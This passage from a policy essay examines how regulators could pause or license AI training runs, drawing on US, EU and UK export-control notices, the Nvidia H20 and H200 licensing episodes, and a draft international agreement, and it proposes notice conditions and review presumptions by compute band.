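A government that imposes a requirement must normally tell the other member states, but they only have to give the information "due consideration". A competitor in another country might therefore still be free to make the same sale. Article 5 partly addresses this for surveillance technology. If all member states agree that essentially identical sales should need a license, the European Commission publishes the details, and the member states review them at least once a year.

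Britain kept an older version of the EU regulation when it left the EU, so the Secretary of State can notify exporters in much the same way. British law also requires a license if the exporter merely suspects that goods are for weapons of mass destruction. The UK government reports that in 2025 officials stopped unlisted goods from leaving the country in 77 cases because of a risk that they would be used for illicit military purposes or for such weapons. It received nearly 15,000 applications for standard individual licenses that year.

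| | Who can send a notice | What officials must believe | Whom it binds | When exporters must act without a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (supercomputer rule) | A senior BIS official | The risk is unacceptable | The recipient, or everyone if BIS publishes it | When they know of a prohibited use |
| European Union | A national authority | The goods are or may be intended for a listed use | The recipient | When they are aware of a listed use, or in some countries suspect one |
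| Britain | The Secretary of State | The goods are or may be intended for a listed use | The recipient | When they are aware of a listed use, or suspect one involving weapons of mass destruction |

The European and British controls mainly apply to goods that would otherwise be exempt. Britain's open general licences contain a similar condition, so a notice can also stop an exporter from using a general authorization.

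### Nvidia's H20

The H20 fell just under the 2023 limits set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so Nvidia could sell it in China "unlicensed and uncontrolled", as BIS later put it. The supercomputer rule still applied if Nvidia knew a buyer was building a supercomputer. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that thought Tencent had "very likely" broken that rule by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

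On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export H20 chips to China. Five days later, it said the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS no longer had to show what Nvidia knew about any particular buyer. The government also restricted AMD's MI308.

Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. According to NVIDIA (2025), the notice kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion worth. The notice also led to a $4.5 billion charge, because the company had stock and supply contracts for a chip designed mainly for China. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter, roughly 15% of what its revenue would otherwise have been.

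The restriction lasted about three months. On July 14, Nvidia announced that it had applied to resume sales and that the government had promised it licenses, according to California Insider's *National Security Experts Urge Lutnick to Stop Sales of Nvidia AI Chips*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that this was part of a trade deal in which China would lift its ban on exports of rare earths, which are used to make magnets. A letter from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing the H20 controls as "a negotiating chip". In the remarks it quotes, neither official argued that the security risk had fallen.

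In August, Nvidia agreed to pay for its licenses. In December, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, which lawmakers called a stark reversal of the April decision, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*.

The notice stopped sales quickly, whereas rewriting the rule to cover the A800 had taken BIS a year. The government had also used a notice effectively in August 2022, when talks with Japan and the Netherlands about joint controls were going slowly and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get the H100. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), officials privately told Nvidia that two of its chips now needed licenses.

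Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out a general rule for advanced chips. It also informed the public that Americans needed a license for certain work supporting chip production in China, and created a temporary general license to limit supply chain disruption. The private notice had served as a stopgap while officials wrote the general rule, whereas the 2025 notice ended up being used for bargaining.

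### Halting a run under the draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains two similar powers. Under Article IV(2)(e), if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the Technical Body can order a pause to "a training run or class of training runs" until it considers them safe. An order could therefore bind one developer or everyone running the same kind of training. The evidence for an order would come mainly from checkpoints.

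The other power lets the Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, change FLOP thresholds in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. The Director-General can also use this power to change the number of chips allowed outside monitored facilities or the boundaries of restricted research. If a new method made runs of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP dangerous, the Director-General could lower the threshold for requiring permission from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP that day, and the two governments would have 30 days to decide whether to keep it.

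The expiry date is a sensible limit on one person's power, but Article IV(2)(e) provides a way around it. If the Technical Body paused all runs between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP as a class, the effect would be close to lowering the ban's threshold to 10²³ FLOP, and the order would have no expiry date. Article IV also doesn't define "worrisome" or require the Technical Body to give reasons.

The United States could use its Executive Council veto to cancel an order that halted an American run, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. The wording suggests that neither country could veto an emergency threshold change during its first 30 days, but pause orders have no such protection.

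Officials would also have trouble stopping a single small run. If they heard that a company was using an exempt run of 10²¹ FLOP to train a model on virus genomes, the Director-General could lower the threshold for everyone, or perhaps restrict the research, but could not send that company a notice. A European-style catch-all control would allow such a notice, but officials would have to act quickly, because 16 H100s can finish a run of that size in less than two days.

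### A notice for AI training

A pause law could combine the American procedure with the draft agreement's 30-day limit:

1. An inspector may pause an authorized run for up to 72 hours after recording a specific sign that it falls outside its class or is producing a dangerous ability.
2. The regulator may then issue a notice requiring an individual license if evidence about the run shows an unacceptable risk. Such evidence includes a test score above the limit for the class, a mismatch with the developer's declaration, credible information about how someone plans to use the model, or a dangerous result from a similar run.
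3. The notice may be oral, but the regulator must send written reasons within two working days. It may leave out secret evidence only if it shows that evidence to an independent panel.
4. The developer must save a checkpoint, stop training and list every copy of the model. It may not use, copy, move or delete any checkpoint without permission. The regulator may test them.
5. The notice lapses after 30 days. The panel may extend it once, for another 30 days, if the regulator needs more time to decide on the license.
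6. If the reason for the notice applies to other runs in the class, the regulator must notify those developers too, and propose a change to the published authorization within 30 days.
7. A developer that discovers any of the signs in condition 2 must pause the run and report it without waiting for a notice.
8. The regulator may lift a notice only because of what it has learned about the run or the developer, never in return for money or a concession on another matter.

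Condition 2 needs its evidence standard because a simple cost-benefit comparison would justify stopping almost any run. The national weather service's run of 5 × 10²² FLOP uses 64 H100s for a little over three weeks. Leaving those chips idle for 30 days after a notice, at $3 an hour each, would cost about $138,000. With the earlier figures of a $1 trillion loss and a reviewer who catches one dangerous run in ten, stopping the run would be worth that cost if the chance that it was dangerous exceeded one in about 720,000. A regulator that relied on this calculation could stop every run in the class, which would make the general authorization meaningless. Officials should therefore need evidence about the run itself, beyond the general possibility that a model is dangerous.

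A mistaken notice should usually do less harm than that. Nvidia was left with chips it had built for a market it could no longer supply, whereas a developer can save a checkpoint, use its hardware for other work and later resume from the same point. Suppose that on the tenth day of the weather run, inspectors' software finds text in files that should contain only numbers. An inspector pauses the run. The text turns out to be a few thousand comments from people who staffed old weather stations, and training resumes two days later. If the text had been a large collection of chemistry papers, the regulator would have issued a notice, and the weather service would have had to apply for a license or go back to a checkpoint from before the model saw the papers.

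Developers must wait to delete checkpoints because officials may need to compare several of them to find out when an ability appeared, and because a developer could otherwise delete them to hide evidence. Condition 7 should also use the American definition of knowledge, or developers could avoid reporting dangerous abilities by never testing for them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) November 2026 rule on remote access to chips shows how to treat activity already in progress when the concern is less urgent. According to BIS, data centers already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Some shipments already on their way get 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster. A 90-day grace period would be useless against a dangerous training run, since the weather model would be finished in a quarter of that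 time. It would suit a policy change unrelated to danger, such as a decision to stop authorizing a class of runs because inspectors were overworked.

### Whether developers could still rely on a general authorization

One objection is that an authorization is of little use if officials can suspend it with a telephone call. Nvidia followed the published limits and still lost billions of dollars in sales. A notice can also bind one company and not its competitors, so officials can use it to reward friends and punish critics, and the public may never learn their reasons. A letter about the H200 sales on the Senate Banking Committee's website includes a complaint about a "lack of transparency on how the Department makes export decisions".

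Notices can be abused, but published rules are open to political bargaining too. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed organizations. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS suspended this rule less than two months later because of trade negotiations with China, although the rule applied to every exporter. Taking away the power to send notices would make it harder to favor a single company, which is the purpose of conditions 6 and 8, but it would not stop a government from trading safety rules for other things. Even John Moolenaar, a critic of the H20 decision and the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked for a new set of rules instead of another ban on the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

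The objection about reliability is weaker when the alternative is an individual license. If officials stopped one authorized run in ten for the full 30 days, the average delay would be three days per run, compared with 62 days for American export licenses. A developer with a deadline might still worry more about a small chance of a long interruption than about a wait it could plan for. The regulator should therefore publish how many notices it sends, how long they last and how many it later lifts.

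Defenders of notices also argue that without them, officials would have to draw classes far more narrowly. How much more narrowly depends on how often a notice would arrive in time. Let p be the chance that a run in the class is dangerous, s the share of dangerous runs that officials would stop before anyone could use or copy the model, and r the highest risk per run that they will accept. They can authorize the class if

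p × (1 − s) ≤ r

If notices would stop half of the dangerous runs, officials could accept a class of runs twice as risky as they could without notices. If notices would stop 90%, they could accept a class ten times as risky.

For a model that can only outline tumors on scans, p is so low that notices would barely affect the decision. Notices would matter more for fine-tuning in alignment research, where tests of a checkpoint might show that a model's skills were improving when only its conduct was supposed to change. But people often discover a general-purpose model's abilities only after its release, when s is zero. Officials could raise s by keeping the finished model in the monitored data center until it passed its final tests. For abilities that those tests would miss, officials would have to define the class as narrowly as if they could not send notices.

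## Presumption of approval or presumption of denial

A developer must apply for an individual license if it receives a notice or if its training run never fit a class. The reviewer will often have to decide without knowing whether the finished model would be dangerous. American export officials regularly face similar uncertainty, and their rules usually set a presumption of approval or denial in advance.

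### Four review policies

Under a presumption of approval, officials grant a license unless they find a good reason to refuse. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS adopted this policy in September 2025 for controlled goods that support Syria's economic development, such as telecommunications and water equipment. Goods for Syria that could also have military uses get case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application without a stated default.

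Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a good reason to approve it. This is the usual policy for companies on the Entity List. A policy of denial is stricter and allows only stated exceptions. For example, BIS has a policy of denial for exports to Crimea, but it reviews an application case by case if a Treasury general license allows the transaction.

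BIS can apply more than one review policy to the same company. It reviews applications to supply Huawei with certain foreign-made items case by case if the items support only telecommunications below the 5G level, and otherwise presumes denial.

It isn't obvious how strong a presumption should be. According to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a House committee recommended a presumption of denial for all sales to Entity List companies and wanted it to mean refusal "in essentially every instance", which would make it almost the same as a policy of denial.

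### Over 2,100 licenses, then 16

BIS granted over 2,100 licenses for Entity List companies under the Biden administration, or about 44 a month. In the last three quarters of 2025 it granted 16, or fewer than two a month. These figures come from BIS under President Trump, which was describing its own record and accused the previous administration of "rubber-stamping" applications.

Most of the 2,100 licenses were for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) explains that these two companies, unlike most on the list, were subject to licensing policies that called for case-by-case review. Officials set those policies in 2019 and 2020, during Trump's first term. The high count therefore doesn't show that officials were ignoring a presumption of denial.

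From 2018 to 2023, BIS and the other departments reviewed 3,934 applications involving Entity List companies in China. They approved 2,641, or about two-thirds, but these made up only 38% of the total value of the applications. Some of the approved exports to Huawei were office furniture and exercise equipment.

Approval rates are also a poor measure of strictness because companies tend to apply when they expect to succeed, as BIS pointed out in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). Denial rates can mislead too, because officials can return an application without approving or denying it. In one set of data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, officials denied only 8% of applications for listed Chinese companies.

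The figure of 16 is hard to interpret without knowing how many companies applied. Officials may have refused more applications, companies may have stopped applying, or applications may still be pending. A July letter from the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. In any case, a change of leadership probably explains much of the fall. Case-by-case review is especially sensitive to such changes because it sets no default that officials must justify departing from.

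### The 2026 change for AI chips

On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips sold to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters seeking this review to certify that the sale does not delay orders from American customers, that shipments of the chip to China do not exceed half of those to American customers, that an independent American laboratory tests the chips, and that the buyer screens remote users. Without these certifications, the presumption of denial still applies.

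BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal isn't the default. The default therefore affects both which proposals officials see and how they decide on them.

From December 2025 through May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and BIS approved over 879,000, or about 26%, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists seven approvals for exactly 75,000 chips each. This repetition suggests that officials applied a standard cap, which would make case-by-case review less individual than its name implies.

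Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also reviewing imports case by case, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

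Pressure from leadership may also have affected the approvals. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, an article in The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If so, applicants for these chips faced something closer to a presumption of approval, regardless of the published policy.

### How safe a run has to be

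A regulator could base its defaults on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let B be the benefit of a safe run, H the loss from a harmful one, and p the probability of serious harm. The expected value of approving the run is

(1 − p) × B − p × H

Refusing it has a value of zero. Approval is therefore better only if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, which rearranges to

p < B / (B + H)

If H is a thousand times B, p must be below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

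The table also shows how many harmless runs officials would need if they had no other evidence. If n similar runs have all been harmless, officials can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

| H compared with B | Approve only if p is below | Harmless runs needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 30 |
| 100 times | 1% | 300 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 times | 0.001% | 300,000 |

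Developers had released roughly 1,300 models above 10²² FLOP by mid-2025, according to the estimate used earlier for a regulator's workload. Even if all of them were harmless, we could conclude only that p is below about 0.23%. That bound wouldn't justify approval if H were a thousand times B. Models that use newer methods may also be more dangerous.

Officials therefore need other grounds for approving a run. They might know that the model can produce only harmless outputs, as with a program that marks tumors on scans. Or they might have reason to think H is small. H should include only the harm that the new model would add, and a model weaker than models that anyone can already download adds little. If H were only ten times B, officials could approve the run at any p below 9%.

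Refusal also loses less than B when the developer can reapply with better evidence. Suppose waiting would lose a tenth of B, and the new evidence would show whether the run was dangerous. If H is a thousand times B, approving the run immediately makes sense only if p is below about 0.01%.

### When the evidence can't settle the matter

The choice of presumption matters most when the evidence is consistent with values of p both above and below the limit. If the limit is 0.1%, a reviewer who estimates p at one in 100,000 should approve the run under either presumption, and a reviewer who estimates it at one in 50 should refuse it under either.

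A run that uses an unfamiliar training method could easily be such a case. Suppose the reviewer thinks p is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 100,000. The average is about 0.5%, five times the limit, so the formula favors refusal even though she thinks the run has a 50% chance of being extremely safe. When the possible loss is this large, the worst plausible estimate largely determines the average. Scher and colleagues set a low limit for their ban for a similar reason.

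In practice, few reviewers could defend a figure like one in 100 for a method nobody has tried, and a presumption lets them decide without one. It also determines who has to produce the evidence. Under a presumption of denial, a developer that wants to proceed has a reason to run small experiments first and share the results. Under a presumption of approval, officials have to find any problems themselves, so the developer has a reason to submit as little as it can.

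A presumption of denial is harder on small developers, who may not be able to afford the experiments. It can also become a ban in practice if officials never say what evidence would be enough. The regulator should therefore publish examples of evidence that has persuaded it, with trade secrets removed.

### What silence means

A presumption of approval or denial is of little use if officials never decide. A law could treat a missed deadline as approval or refusal, or pass the application to someone else.

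Export rules already use deemed approval, which treats a department that misses its deadline as having approved the application, and notice-of-intent permits work similarly for the public. Deemed approval protects developers from a slow regulator, but an overloaded regulator would let through training runs whose applications nobody had read. If it received 600 applications a year and missed the deadline on a tenth of them, 60 runs would start unexamined. Developers might also try to cause delays by submitting confusing applications, so the clock should stop while officials wait for answers to their questions.

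Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an inspector can block a training run indefinitely by not responding. Deemed denial, which treats an application as refused if the regulator misses its deadline, would at least give the developer a decision to appeal, but the regulator wouldn't have to explain it. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security must send its reasons within five days of deciding to refuse an export license, according to its *Denial of license applications*.

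Escalating late applications avoids the problems of both presumptions if the next reviewer makes a decision. The 90-day limit on export reviews hasn't ensured this, so a pause law could automatically transfer late applications to an independent panel, give the panel 14 days to decide, and require it to publish how many it received. The panel would need its own staff to avoid creating another backlog.

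### The draft agreement's two presumptions

The draft agreement contains two opposing presumptions. It allows a presumption of approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in carved-out activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. If someone trains above the limits without authorization, it presumes they are trying to build superintelligence.

The presumption of approval and the presumption of hostile purpose are compatible because they apply at different times. The first guides decisions about a run that the developer has declared and inspectors can watch. The second applies after someone has avoided that process, which a developer with an innocent project had little reason to do.

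Developers can also exceed the training limit by accident, so a violation doesn't prove hostile intent. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 developers secretly want to build superintelligence and all train above the limit without permission, while 20 of the others do so by mistake. Two-thirds of the violators are then innocent, but the chance that any one of them is hostile is still one in three, hundreds of times the 0.1% limit. That chance is easily high enough to justify stopping the run and securing the model, though far too low to justify sending anyone to prison.

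The presumption should therefore apply to the emergency response but not to the punishment.

### A default for each band

Missile export controls already set different defaults for rockets of different sizes. Under the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate missile exports, complete rockets that can carry 500 kilograms or more for at least 300 kilometers face a "strong presumption of denial", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021). Rockets with the same range but a smaller payload get a more flexible case-by-case review.

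A pause regulator could do something similar, with adjustments for features that matter more than size. This table uses the draft agreement's limits and leaves out runs that fit a general authorization:

| Run | Default | If officials miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, carved-out activity, harmless outputs | Presumption of approval | The run may start, and inspectors can still stop it |
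| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, approved methods, expected to be weaker than models anyone can download | Presumption of approval | The run may start, and inspectors can still stop it |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, new method or highly capable starting model | Presumption of denial | The run waits while a panel decides |
| All other runs from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Presumption of denial | The run waits while a panel decides |
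| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Policy of denial, with exceptions for carved-out activities | The application fails |

No row in the table uses case-by-case review. Such review gives officials the most room to bargain, and the export record suggests that its results can change sharply with the people in charge. A presumption doesn't prevent those changes, but officials who depart from it have to explain why.

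The comparison with downloadable models should use only models released before the pause. Otherwise, a developer could loosen the rule for everyone by releasing a stronger model. Officials should also review the bands every year as algorithms improve.

The Dutch hospital group's language model would have a presumption of approval. It would use an approved optimizer and 5 × 10²² FLOP, about 1% of the computation used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. Officials could still refuse if they found something worrying in the data, such as a large collection of virus research. Reinforcement learning to make Kimi K2.5 better at coding would face a presumption of denial even if it used the same amount of computation as the hospital model, because Kimi K2.5 is already highly capable.

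Alignment research that needs new reinforcement learning would usually face a presumption of denial too. But its benefit may be much larger than a commercial run's, because a good result could make many later models safer. If B is ten times as large and H is the same, officials can accept almost ten times the risk. They should count that benefit only if the researchers can explain what they expect to learn.
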